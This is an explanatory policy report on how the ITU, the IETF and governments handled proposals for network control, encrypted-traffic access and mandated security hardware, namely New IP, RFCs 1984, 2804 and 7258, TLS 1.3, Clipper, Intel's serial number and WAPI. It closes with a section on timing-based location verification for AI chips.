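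Some of Huawei's ideas went to the IETF, as the March 2020 letter had invited. The Internet Society lists drafts on flexible addresses and on problems with IP, submitted from July 2020. Participants held a side meeting on internet addressing alongside an IETF meeting in November 2021, but it produced no concrete proposal.

Meanwhile, Study Group 13 completed its list of Questions for the next study period. The list in the ITU's *Executive summary of the SG13 meeting* (2021) includes neither of the New IP Questions. But the ITU was still writing standards for tools that can serve state control. At the same meeting, the group approved a standard for deep packet inspection, in which network equipment examines the data inside a packet as well as its header. Operators use it to manage traffic, and governments use it to censor and monitor.

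A week after the 2024 standards assembly in New Delhi, Reid (2024) told European network operators in the presentation *WTSA-24 Update* that New IP "looks to be dead". Reid reported that nothing like it had come up at the assembly and that Huawei's New IP team seemed to have disbanded. Reid also said that nobody had proposed New IP for the 2022 assembly, although Badran lists a reference to intrinsic security there. Both could be right if Reid meant the protocol itself and Badran meant anything derived from it.

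The argument over the ITU's role continued without New IP. Some delegates at New Delhi wanted a resolution to say that the move to IPv6 is inherently insecure, which would have given the ITU's security group a reason to write standards for it. DNSRF's *WTSA-24* reports that this proposal failed, as did vague wording that seemed to call for governments to help manage internet addresses. The final resolution gave more recognition to the regional registries, such as the RIPE NCC, that already allocate addresses. It also calls for a faster move to IPv6, which New IP might have replaced (ITU, 2024). A separate resolution on numbering and addressing added no new internet work, according to the Internet Society's *WTSA 24 Resolution Matrix* (2024).

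Study Group 13 still works on future networks. The ITU's *Executive summary of the SG13 meeting* (2025) reports that the group considered 276 contributions in March 2025, at the first meeting of its current four-year period. Huawei has moved towards improving IP. In March 2026 it launched a paper on "target IP networks for 2030" (Huawei, 2026), with the IPv6 Forum and leading carriers present. The company still promises users security and a guaranteed experience by 2030, as it did with New IP, but now on networks that run IP.

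### Why New IP failed

Opponents at the ITU argued that nobody had shown a need for the work and that it belonged at the IETF. The written record supports these objections best. Badran calls the gap analysis from the ITU's own group on the networks of 2030 "very high-level", and the Europeans still found no detailed case in December. Huawei's supporters could fairly have replied that a Question only opens a study, so their opponents were demanding the results before the research. But in 2019 the sponsors had asked for a top-down design led by the ITU, which is much more than a study. That request made it hard to separate the technical dispute from the rivalry between institutions.

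Geopolitics could explain how governments divided. The United States, Japan and most of Europe opposed the proposal, while Chinese companies and Russia supported it. The Internet Governance Project thought Huawei's involvement alone guaranteed that New IP would be treated as political. However, the RIPE NCC had filed its objections before the *Financial Times* articles appeared, and operators had financial reasons to object. Distrust of China may have made governments work harder to stop the proposal, though they would be unlikely to admit it in official papers. Those papers contain no evidence that the Questions would have passed if a European company had written them.

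New IP never became a finished standard, so the thousands of independent networks that would have had to adopt it never had the chance to refuse. Experience with IPsec and the slow move to IPv6 suggests that most would have refused it or adopted only a few parts. The need for their adoption still affected the outcome at an earlier stage. ETNO and GSMA, which represented many of the companies that would have had to install the protocol, both signed the joint paper asking the ITU to drop it.

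## What did the IETF do when governments and firms asked for access to encrypted traffic?

IETF participants had been arguing publicly about surveillance for more than twenty years before the IETF's letter on New IP, which did not discuss it. Between 1996 and 2018 they made four decisions on whether anyone besides the sender and the recipient should be able to read internet traffic. Governments wanted access for police and intelligence work. In 2017 and 2018 the pressure came from large companies that wanted to inspect traffic on their own networks.

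### Key escrow and weak encryption, 1996

In the early 1990s, US export rules kept most strong encryption out of products for foreign customers, so companies sold them versions with short keys. The government also promoted key escrow, most famously with the Clipper Chip. Under key escrow, a third party stores copies of encryption keys so that the authorities can obtain them.

Two bodies that lead the IETF's work replied in a joint statement, RFC 1984. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) approves standards, and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) looks after the internet's overall design. The IAB and IESG (1996) objected to export controls, limits on key length, compulsory key escrow and bans on encryption.

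Short keys are weak because an attacker can try every possible key. The two boards pointed out that if one country can do this, so can others, including unfriendly ones. Faster computers would also expose messages that had been safe when people sent them.

Escrow has a different weakness, which is that it collects keys in one place and so gives attackers a new target. Modern encryption depends entirely on the secrecy of the keys, so careful designers try never to let a key leave its owner's equipment. If an escrow centre also held the keys that people use for digital signatures, anyone with access could sign in their names, and a defendant could claim that the government had forged the evidence. Escrow also would not help a company that works in two countries that distrust each other, because neither government would want to disclose keys to the other.

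The boards also argued that serious criminals would encrypt messages with their own software, then send them through the approved system to avoid suspicion. Careful criminals might do this, but police also catch many who are careless. The boards called the benefit to law enforcement "marginal or illusory" but gave no figures. Their argument about exports was better. They said no country could contain encryption, because textbooks described the methods and any hobbyist could program a PC to use them. This argument doesn't apply to AI accelerators, because only a few companies can make them.

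RFC 1984 did not bind any government. In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates export controls, tightened its limits on encryption software. The two boards could only "deplore" the change, in the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998). The United States relaxed its own rules in 2000, but the weak encryption methods outlasted them. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026) lists methods that software must no longer use, and a few of them have "EXPORT" in their names and keys of only 40 bits.

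Key escrow was under debate again by 2015. That September, the IESG raised RFC 1984 to Best Current Practice status, the IETF's category for agreed guidance. One reason, according to the IESG's *Document Action*, was that the RFC's principles had "held up well".

### Wiretapping, 2000

For telephone networks, by contrast, the US Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994, which required carriers to make sure their equipment could isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to officials with legal authority for a tap. Carriers did not have to decrypt calls that customers had encrypted themselves. Officials could not dictate a design under the Act, but a carrier that followed its industry's technical standard would count as complying, which gave the industry a strong reason to write one. The Act exempted "information services", so at first it did not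 cover most of the internet.

Internet telephony made that exemption harder to apply. In 1999 an IETF working group was designing a protocol for the parts of a distributed telephone switch, and some participants asked whether it should support interception. The IESG put the question to the whole organization that October. IESG's *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept* (1999) stated that a wiretap capability is by definition a security hole, but it also gave the best arguments for supporting interception. Companies that employed IETF participants might be unable to sell equipment without it. If the IETF refused, another body might do the work, and the IETF might lose some control over its own standards. If somebody had to build the function, perhaps the IETF could make it more secure and ensure that its use was reliably logged.

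The IETF had also ignored governments before. It required every device that met the IPv6 standard to be capable of encryption, at a time when companies could not export such devices from the United States.

Close to 500 people subscribed to a mailing list on whether to add interception, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington that November. Some thought governments had no right to wiretap at all. Others thought somebody would build the function anyway and that the people who had developed the technology should do it. In a show of hands, a sizable part of the audience abstained. Many people spoke against adding interception, and few spoke strongly in favour.

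The IETF announced in RFC 2804, *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (IAB and IESG, 2000), that it would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing standards. One reason was that interception laws differ between countries, while the IETF's standards apply everywhere. Another was that a hidden tap makes a system more complex, because the system must be able to deliver a conversation to a third party without alerting the people in it. That complexity creates more room for mistakes, so it lowers security even when nobody is using the tap.

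The boards also doubted that new features were necessary. Police could already tap unencrypted traffic with ordinary diagnostic tools, and the boards saw no engineering solution for tapping traffic that users had properly encrypted end to end. Governments therefore lost less from the refusal than it might seem.

RFC 2804 takes no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, because participants disagreed and because nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire". The boards did not want to suppress interception designs, and asked companies to publish them so that outsiders could look for flaws.

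The IETF defined wiretapping fairly narrowly. Monitoring counted only if a third party deliberately targeted the sender or the recipient, the sender expected confidentiality, and neither the sender nor any recipient knew about the third party. Random monitoring of a large population did not count unless someone then filtered the results to find particular people.

### Mass surveillance, 2014

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. The documents described intelligence agencies collecting internet traffic on a scale that RFC 2804 had hardly addressed. No government had asked the IETF for help, and the agencies had exploited the fact that much traffic was unencrypted.

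IETF participants debated their response at a meeting in November 2013, and *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded their consensus as RFC 7258. The RFC uses "attack" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that defeats the intentions of the people communicating, without their agreement. A spy agency, an advertiser and a criminal can collect traffic in the same way despite their different motives, so a protocol's designers cannot block the criminal and let the agency through.

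RFC 7258 requires people who write IETF specifications to be able to explain how they have considered mass monitoring and, where relevant, to justify their design. It does not promise to prevent surveillance. Farrell and Tschofenig hoped that better protocols would make surveillance more expensive, or force agencies that had worked secretly to act openly. They conceded that the IETF does not control which protocols companies deploy, and that it could not address the legal and political problems.

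The IETF made an exception for some monitoring. Spam filters have to read email, and operators have to watch packets to keep a network running, so the IETF considered it unacceptable to make networks "unmanageable". Companies with large data centres soon had reason to rely on that exception.

### How TLS 1.3 stopped passive decryption

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a client, such as a web browser, and a server. Before they can encrypt anything, the two sides need to agree on a secret without revealing it to anyone who is watching. Earlier versions of TLS offered several ways to do this, including RSA key exchange, named after its three inventors. It works in four steps:

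1. The server sends the client a certificate that contains its public key.
2. The client makes up a random secret, encrypts it with the public key and sends it back.
3. The server decrypts the secret with its private key.
4. Both sides calculate the session's encryption keys from the secret.

A monitoring device with a copy of the private key can also carry out step 3. It needs only a copy of the packets and does not have to interfere with the connection. The packets can be old recordings, so an agency that stores a company's traffic for years can read all of it once it obtains the private key by theft or court order.

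TLS 1.3 removed RSA key exchange. Its standard handshake uses ephemeral Diffie-Hellman, in which each side picks a temporary private number for every session. Real systems use very large numbers, but small ones show how it works. Suppose both sides publicly agree on 5 and 23. The client picks 3 as its private number, raises 5 to the power of 3, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The server picks 7, does the same and sends 17.

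The client now raises 17 to the power of 3 and divides by 23, which leaves a remainder of 14. The server raises 10 to the power of 7, divides by 23, and also gets a remainder of 14. That is their shared secret, although neither side has sent it. An eavesdropper who sees 10 and 17 would need the 3 or the 7 to calculate it, and nobody knows a practical way to work those out on an ordinary computer when the numbers are as large as those in real use.

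Both sides then discard their private numbers. The server keeps a long-term private key, but uses it only to sign the handshake and prove its identity. Someone who steals that key can impersonate the server in later connections, but only by intervening in each one as it happens. The thief still can't read recordings of past sessions, a property called forward secrecy. In 1996 the IAB and IESG had already warned that forward secrecy was generally incompatible with key escrow.

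### The dispute over data centres

This also shut out companies that had copied their own servers' keys into monitoring equipment to find intruders, detect fraud, satisfy auditors and work out why an application had failed. In *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (July 2017), Green, Droms and colleagues proposed a way to preserve this monitoring. A server would use the same Diffie-Hellman private number for every connection, and the company would copy it to each monitoring device. In the example above, the server would always use 7, and a device that knew this could calculate the 14 as soon as it saw the client's 10.

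Green and colleagues meant this for traffic inside a company's network. Customers' browsers would still connect to the edge of the network with temporary keys. They admitted that the design was a "deliberate weakening of some security properties", since anyone who stole the fixed number could decrypt every session that had used it. But they thought the alternatives were worse. Exporting the temporary keys would mean handling billions of them, and decrypting traffic at extra machines on its route would add cost and delay. Logs would not be enough either, because programmers could not foresee every fault well enough to log it.

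The proposal's supporters argued that a company sharing its own secrets was not wiretapping. In their slides for the IETF (2017) meeting in Prague, they called the matter "strictly an engineering problem". They were right under the definition in RFC 2804, because the server's owner is a recipient and knows about the monitoring. But the definition was a poor guide to whether the design was safe, because it also doesn't count a company as wiretapping when it passes its customers' messages to a government under a secret order.

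In Prague the chairs asked the room to hum for or against working on the problem. Housley (2017), who co-wrote the proposal, reported that the room was evenly split. He regretted that the chairs had not also asked about a version that required the client's consent.

*TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2018) described an option in which the client would signal that it accepted monitoring. The server would then encrypt the session's secrets with a key that authorized monitors could reconstruct, and include the result in its reply. The client would know that others could read the session, but not who they were. Housley and Droms expected a single organization to run the server and the monitors, but acknowledged that the design did not guarantee this.

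| Method | What a passive monitor needs | What the client can tell |
|---|---|---|
| RSA key exchange | The server's long-term private key | Nothing about who else holds the key |
| Ephemeral Diffie-Hellman | A separate secret for every session | Whether the server sends a new public value each time |
| Static Diffie-Hellman (Green and colleagues) | The server's fixed private number | That the server repeats its public value, if the client checks |
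| Opt-in extension (Housley and Droms) | The private key issued to monitors | That others have access, but not who |

The TLS working group discussed the opt-in design on 19 March 2018. According to the minutes (IETF, 2018), one participant warned that states might require operators to hand over the monitoring keys for all traffic in their territory. Another pointed out that an intruder in a monitored network could copy everything that crossed it. Kathleen Moriarty asked whether the authors could restrict the design to connections between servers in a data centre. They replied that this would not work because in some companies the client, such as a payment terminal in a shop, was outside the data centre.

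That answer probably hurt the proposal most. A tool used only on one company's internal network threatens few outsiders, but this one had to work with clients outside that network. The chairs asked for another hum and found "no consensus to adopt". Two days later, they announced that the IESG had approved the TLS 1.3 draft, and the standard came out that August as *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018).

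Tony Rutkowski followed the meeting remotely and wrote that day, in the email exchange *the IETF participant choice* (2018), that proponents had explained the need very well and that the IETF had turned down countless similar initiatives over several decades. The reply was that nobody had yet properly analyzed the alternatives, so it was too early to weaken TLS. Supporters had listed their objections to each alternative, but mostly as short assertions about cost and scale.

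### The work that went elsewhere

Later in 2018, the European institute ETSI published a variant of TLS with a static key. It first called the variant eTLS, then renamed it Enterprise Transport Security after the IETF objected. In *TLS clients reject static DH*, Gillmor (2018) judged the variant very similar to the design that Green and colleagues had proposed, and complained that it addressed none of the earlier criticisms. Gillmor wanted clients to refuse to connect to any server that used it.

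The IETF has since tightened its rules. Aviram's document, from July 2026, extends the ban on RSA key exchange to TLS 1.2, so companies that stay on the older version to keep using it no longer follow the standard. The IETF also announced a revised TLS 1.3 that month in *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026). In March, the TLS group had asked its participants whether the revision should forbid reusing a Diffie-Hellman key between connections. One person who replied in the email thread, *WG Consensus Call* (2026), preferred the existing text, which only advised against reuse.

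Even a ban on reusing private numbers would do little to prevent monitoring inside a data centre. A server could calculate a different private number for each session from a secret that it shares with a monitor. The client would receive a new public value every time, so it could not detect the sharing. The company could also hand over the messages after decrypting them, which no encryption protocol can prevent.

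Interception standards for telephone and internet providers also developed outside the IETF. The US Telecommunications Industry Association wrote one for CALEA, and ETSI wrote others for European operators. Cisco, which makes network equipment, described its own interception architecture in an informational RFC in October 2004. The IESG added a note that such designs were vendor-specific and not a topic for IETF standards. *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged* (Baker, 2005) lists Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it refused to consider wiretapping, as a co-author of the Cisco RFC. His role was consistent with that refusal, since RFC 2804 had asked companies to publish their designs.

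### Did refusal protect users or move the control?

The IETF's refusal benefited ordinary users. When a browser connects using TLS 1.3's temporary keys, an eavesdropper cannot later decrypt the traffic with the server's long-term key. An interception feature in the standard would have reached software worldwide, including in countries where no independent court restrains the police. The IAB and IESG warned in 2000 that people use effective tools for purposes their designers never intended, and intruders have since abused interception systems that carriers built for the authorities.

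The opposing argument is that governments and companies got much of what they wanted anyway, in places where fewer people could object. Anyone could read and post to the IETF's mailing list on wiretapping. ETSI publishes its finished standards for free, but its members do most of the drafting. If engineers who cared about privacy had written the interception standards, they might have insisted on better safeguards, as the IESG suggested in 1999.

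The evidence that the IETF's refusal pushed this work to other standards bodies is mixed. CALEA was five years old when the IETF took up the question of wiretapping, and the telephone industry was already writing its own standard, so the refusal cannot have caused that work. ETSI's variant of TLS is a much clearer case, because it closely followed a design that had failed at the IETF. But the public debate had exposed the design's weaknesses before ETSI published its variant.

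Access demands aimed at individual companies get even less public review. In early 2025 the British government ordered Apple to provide access to cloud backups that Apple could not decrypt. The law barred Apple from disclosing the order, and the public learned of it in February only through a leak. Apple stopped offering such backups to new users in Britain. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October the press was reporting a second order, limited to British users' data.

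The Apple case also supports the people who refused. The government needed Apple because it could not read the backups by tapping the network, so Apple could challenge the order before a tribunal and withdraw the feature instead of weakening it. But an order to Apple could affect every user in the country because Apple alone decides how its backups work, while no single company has that power over TLS.

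## What happened to earlier government mandates for security chips and standards?

A government can get a control into equipment without the IETF's agreement. In 1993 the United States promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip of its own design, for voluntary use, and bought thousands of phones containing it, hoping to start a market. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to support WAPI, its own security standard. Between these two efforts, Intel put a serial number in its new processor without any government asking, and met much the same hostility as Clipper.

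### The Clipper Chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a $1,295 add-on for ordinary phones that encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that police had no practical way to break during a call. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed a replacement chip that would let officials decrypt calls, and AT&T agreed to use it. In return, the government agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, as Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

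The government's case for the Clipper chip was more moderate than its reputation suggests. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) said that encryption protects business secrets and private calls but also helps terrorists and drug dealers. It offered the public a stronger cipher than most products had, in a voluntary programme that gave police no new power to listen. Most calls then were unencrypted, so a Clipper phone would have given its owner added protection against everyone except an official who could obtain the keys or a thief who stole them.

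The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher from the NSA. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES, so an attacker trying every key would have had about 16 million times as many to try. Each chip also held a permanent device key. The programme's managers split a copy of that key into two parts, each useless without the other, and gave one to an escrow agent in the Commerce Department and the other to an agent in the Treasury Department.

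The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains how police would have used the keys. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. This contained the key for that call, encrypted with the device key, together with the chip's serial number. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. To decrypt a call, police would:

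1. record the call and open the access field with the family key, which they would hold;
2. read the serial number and take it to both escrow agents with their court order;
3. combine the two parts into the device key;
4. use the device key to recover the key for that call, and then decrypt the conversation.

The device key never changed, so anyone who had it could also decrypt every other call the phone had made or would make. An industry group pointed this out and said the designers could have prevented it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards for federal computers, replied that official procedures would control how the keys were used. The chip's design therefore ensured government access, but limits on that access depended on people following the procedures.

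The cipher, Skipjack, was also deliberately kept secret. NIST explained in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that publishing Skipjack would let others build devices that used the cipher without escrow. A few outside experts with security clearances had examined it and found no shortcut for breaking it, but everyone else had to trust their finding. Secrecy also depended on nobody being able to take the chip apart and read the design. A study of one version of the chip estimated that specialised laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to do so.

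NIST received 320 comments on the standard, and nearly all those from industry and the public opposed it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected 225 of the comments by email, so there was less independent opposition than the total suggests. But seven federal bodies also complained that the government had not explained how the escrow system would work. NIST approved the standard in February 1994 and called its use "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies. It estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

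Many of the comments asked for a guarantee that the government would not later ban other encryption. NIST answered that the administration would not propose such a ban. That September the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, said he would ask Congress for a ban if investigators kept encountering encryption without escrow on wiretaps. The White House disowned the remark, and lawyers at the Congressional Research Service advised that forcing private users to adopt Clipper would require a new law. Freeh's remark still gave opponents a reason to doubt that the scheme would stay voluntary.

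### The short check, and the empty market

In 1994 Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's research laboratories, used a sample card from the NSA to study what stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a genuine access field. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a field that passed a check, but the check value was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possibilities. Blaze found this too short to enforce escrow, because a determined user could send a field that the other chip accepted but that was useless to police, and still have Skipjack's full protection. *The New York Times* put the story on its front page.

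In a reply that Ferguson (1994) reposted as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, NIST said the designers had known about the limit. Manufacturers had wanted no check, because errors on a poor line might make the phones unusable, and had accepted one only if the whole field fitted into 128 bits. The encrypted key took 80 bits and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the check. NIST also argued that the trick was too slow for live phone calls and did not weaken anyone's encryption. Both points were true, and Blaze had already made them in his paper.

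But NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would use a different encryption device. Critics had been making the same objection to the whole scheme. The government answered that a cheap and popular escrowed product would leave little demand for alternatives, so the scheme's success depended on Clipper phones selling well.

The FBI was by far the largest customer for AT&T's encrypting phones, only some of which contained the Clipper chip. At the start of 1993, the FBI's director sent the White House a plan to buy 9,000 of the devices for about $9 million, preferably from the Justice Department's fund of confiscated assets (Sessions 1993), and the FBI bought about that number. AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 encrypting phones of all models by early 1996, according to the National Research Council, while another count puts the total at about 17,000 by autumn 1995. Many of the other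 customers bought an export model without Clipper. Most of the government's own units sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a page of photographs of the phone. No other company ever brought out a complete product based on the chip.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to escrow. The phone cost more than $1,000, and few people may have wanted an encrypting phone at that price, with or without escrow. The programmed chip was only $26 of that, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. AT&T had recalled the original DES model, so the DES and Clipper models never competed for long. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even without the short check, partly because Clipper needed special hardware when software could encrypt for almost nothing.

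The government tried to make escrow more attractive. In February 1994 the White House (1994) promised easier export of products with the chip. In 1995 officials proposed the same for software whose users deposited their keys, but the IETF's leaders rejected that approach in RFC 1984. By the end of the decade the government had given up on escrow and relaxed its export rules. The standard itself remained in effect until NIST's *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015) withdrew it. The only comment on the withdrawal came from an industry group, which supported it.

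Blaze cites the official wiretap report for 2010, in which investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 cases and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. This shows that the 1993 fears about what police would lose without Clipper were exaggerated, at least for that period. But police might not have applied for a wiretap when they expected to hear only encrypted speech, and end-to-end encrypted messaging apps became common only after 2010.

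### Intel's serial number

On 20 January 1999 Intel announced that each Pentium III processor would carry a unique number that software could read. Intel suggested that online shops could use it to help confirm a customer's identity, and that companies could use it to track their computers. The number only identified the chip. It did not give anyone access to data and could not turn the processor off.

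Tech Monitor reported that three privacy groups organised a boycott within four hours. People could use a different name at every website, but a number in the hardware would be the same everywhere and last as long as the computer, so companies could use it to combine their records about a person. The groups also expected the number to spread to uses that Intel had not planned. The World Socialist Web Site (1999) gave the example of word processors that would stamp it on every document.

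Intel replied that users could switch the number off with software, but the number came back on every time the computer restarted. Jason Catlett of Junkbusters, one of the three groups, called this option "unreasonable". Five days after the announcement, Intel gave way and said the number would be off unless the user turned it on, according to CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999).

The groups continued the boycott anyway. The new setting still depended on software that each computer maker had to install, and CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reported in mid-February that Intel did not know whether all of them would install it in time for the launch. A more basic objection was that a website could refuse to admit anyone who kept the number off, so the setting would protect users only if the companies they dealt with accepted either choice. At the end of February, privacy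 groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to stop sales of computers with the number. Intel later agreed to work with computer makers to turn the number off in the factory, according to Nextgov's *Intel* (2000).

Intel's processor serial number was also a poor way to identify people. In *Intel's Processor ID*, the cryptographer Schneier (1999) compared it to an identity card that a shop may not look at, so the shop has to believe whatever number the customer gives. A website could not tell whether a number came from the processor or whether software had made it up. Attestation is meant to solve this problem. Schneier saw one good use for the number, tracking stolen processors, but Intel had ruled it out. Thieves were hijacking lorries full of processors, and a public list of stolen serial numbers would have made the chips almost impossible to sell. Supporters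 of AI chip controls now have a similar use in mind for smuggled accelerators.

In April 2000 an Intel source told the journalist Declan McCullagh that the next processor would not have the ID number because its benefits "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us" (*Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip*, 2000). Intel officially denied that privacy groups had forced the change. A spokesman told The Register that security companies had not adopted the number. Microsoft said it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

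These explanations are compatible. A feature with no important users is easy to give up when it brings bad publicity. None of these reports suggests that the boycott reduced sales. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) argued that the number had never threatened privacy, and blamed Intel for having it switched on at launch.

Intel kept the idea of identifying computers by their hardware, but said that better methods were coming from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group it belonged to. The alliance's work led to the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that most business PCs now contain. The module supports attestation, so it identifies a computer far more reliably than the serial number did. Its designers also let it use different keys with different services, which answers part of the privacy objection.

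### WAPI

In 2003, the encryption in early Wi-Fi equipment was weak, and the IEEE, the engineering association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, had not finished its replacement, 802.11i. To address this, the Chinese government decided to require its own system, WAPI, in wireless equipment sold in China, with a final deadline of 1 June 2004. WAPI worked much like ordinary Wi-Fi but checked devices' identities and encrypted their traffic differently, so existing equipment was incompatible.

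The Chinese government kept WAPI's cipher secret and disclosed it only to selected Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, ZTE and Legend, according to conference material from ANSI, the American standards institute. A foreign company that wanted to sell wireless equipment in China would have had to work with one of them. Slides from a 2006 talk at Stanford University give the number of approved partners as 11.

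Clipper's designers had kept their cipher secret so that nobody could avoid escrow. WAPI's secrecy gave the approved firms power over foreign competitors, who would have had to share technical details with a rival before they could sell anything. The secrecy also kept outsiders from checking WAPI for a back door. The Chinese side said WAPI was more secure than 802.11i, and it may have been, but most people who would have relied on it could not test the claim.

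American companies treated WAPI as a trade issue, and in February 2004 they asked the Bush administration to take a tougher line with Beijing (Mark, 2004, *Wi-Fi Leaders Want to Zap Beijing's WAPI*). Intel, which had helped develop 802.11i, called WAPI an unnecessary trade barrier. The US government objected, and in April, before the deadline, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely.

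China then tried to make WAPI an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, voted on WAPI and 802.11i in parallel ballots that ended in March 2006. According to documents that InformationWeek described, 22% of members supported WAPI and 86% supported 802.11i. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reported that eight of 25 members supported WAPI, which would be 32%. WAPI lost heavily by either count. Lack of openness was one of the voters' main concerns. China had published WAPI's cipher in January 2006, which left outsiders little time to study it.

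CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006) reports that the Chinese standards group behind WAPI accused its American rivals of spreading false information about the standard. The group appealed, and said it had 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled ISO's members. It also blamed Intel, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. Route Fifty's *More WiFi* (2006) reports that the Chinese delegation walked out when ISO met in the Czech Republic in June to hear the appeal.

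WAPI survived in China. After the vote, its promoters said they would keep using it at home, according to the Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006). From 2009, regulators approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, and in 2010 Apple began selling an iPhone in China that supported both. These phones could still use ordinary Wi-Fi, so the rule put WAPI into many devices without making anyone connect through it.

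### What the cases have in common

| | Clipper Chip | Intel's serial number | WAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who required it** | Nobody; the US government promoted and bought it | Intel, in its own processors | The Chinese government, for equipment sold in China |
| **What it did** | Gave officials access to encrypted calls | Identified the processor | Secured wireless links with a cipher that only chosen firms could license |
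| **Who resisted** | Privacy groups, the computer industry, most public commenters | Privacy groups | US companies and the US government, then most ISO members |
| **Why it ended** | Hardly anyone except the government bought it | Bad publicity, and no important software used it | Trade pressure stopped the 2004 rule, but a later one covered phones |

In each case the sponsor promised buyers better security, but much of the benefit would have gone to the police, online shops or Chinese manufacturers. Buyers lost little by encrypting with software, leaving the serial number turned off or buying standard Wi-Fi equipment instead. Clipper and WAPI also used secret ciphers, which made the promise of security harder to believe. Both governments eventually published the ciphers. The NSA released Clipper's, called Skipjack, in 1998, after the programme had ended.

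The cases give mixed evidence on how much the function of a control matters. Intel's serial number provoked a boycott within hours, even though it only identified the chip and did not let the police listen. Supporters of location checks therefore cannot assume that a limited function will prevent opposition. But the Pentium III was a consumer product, and people objected that its number would expose what they did online. A company with ten thousand accelerators in a data centre already keeps a list of their serial numbers, and has less of this kind of privacy to lose.

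Clipper and WAPI also differ as evidence on whether a government can get what it wants by making a control compulsory. Clipper was voluntary and failed because customers ignored it. Pressure from another government stopped China's first attempt to impose WAPI, but that pressure did not last. By 2010, phone makers had to either support WAPI or sell phones without Wi-Fi in one of the world's largest markets, and even Apple complied. Supporting WAPI alongside ordinary Wi-Fi had little downside for them by then, since China had published the cipher and customers could ignore WAPI.

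## How can a chip prove where it is, and how reliable is the proof?

Unlike Intel's serial number, a secret key that signs a chip's answers can prove the chip's identity, but a signature alone does not show where the chip is. Ping-based location verification adds evidence of location by timing the answer.

### Timing a signed reply

The location check times the signed exchange used in attestation. A landmark server, whose location is known, records when it sends the chip a new random number and when the signed reply arrives. If the signature is valid, the server uses the elapsed time to calculate the greatest distance the messages could have covered.

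No signal travels faster than light, which gives a firm limit:

distance ≤ speed × (round-trip time − least possible processing time) / 2

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to produce a signature. That leaves at most 9 milliseconds of travel, or 4.5 in each direction. Light covers 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 1,350 km from the landmark. In optical fibre, light travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 900 km. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China under either limit, because the nearest point there is more than 2,000 km away.

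The server does all the timing, so an owner gains nothing by resetting the chip's clock. But the processing time that the server subtracts must be the shortest possible. Each millisecond of the round trip corresponds to 150 km at the speed of light in a vacuum, so if an owner found a way to sign in 0.2 milliseconds and the server still subtracted 1 millisecond, the chip could be 120 km beyond the calculated limit. A cautious operator could subtract nothing, which would raise the limit in the example to 1,500 km and still exclude mainland China.

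Most AI accelerators cannot carry out this exchange over the internet by themselves. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an outline of how to build such a system that names no author, proposes that the server's CPU relay the messages. The accelerator would still produce the signature, and the design would have to stop the CPU from copying the signing key.

### Why delay cannot bring a chip closer

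An owner can delay a reply or send it by a longer route, but that only lengthens the round trip and makes the chip look farther away. The owner also cannot prepare the reply early, because only the server knows the random number until it arrives.

Suppose smugglers move a chip to Shenzhen and leave a computer in Singapore to answer in its place. The computer does not have the chip's key, so it has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the round trip takes more than 17 milliseconds, so the computer cannot answer within 10.

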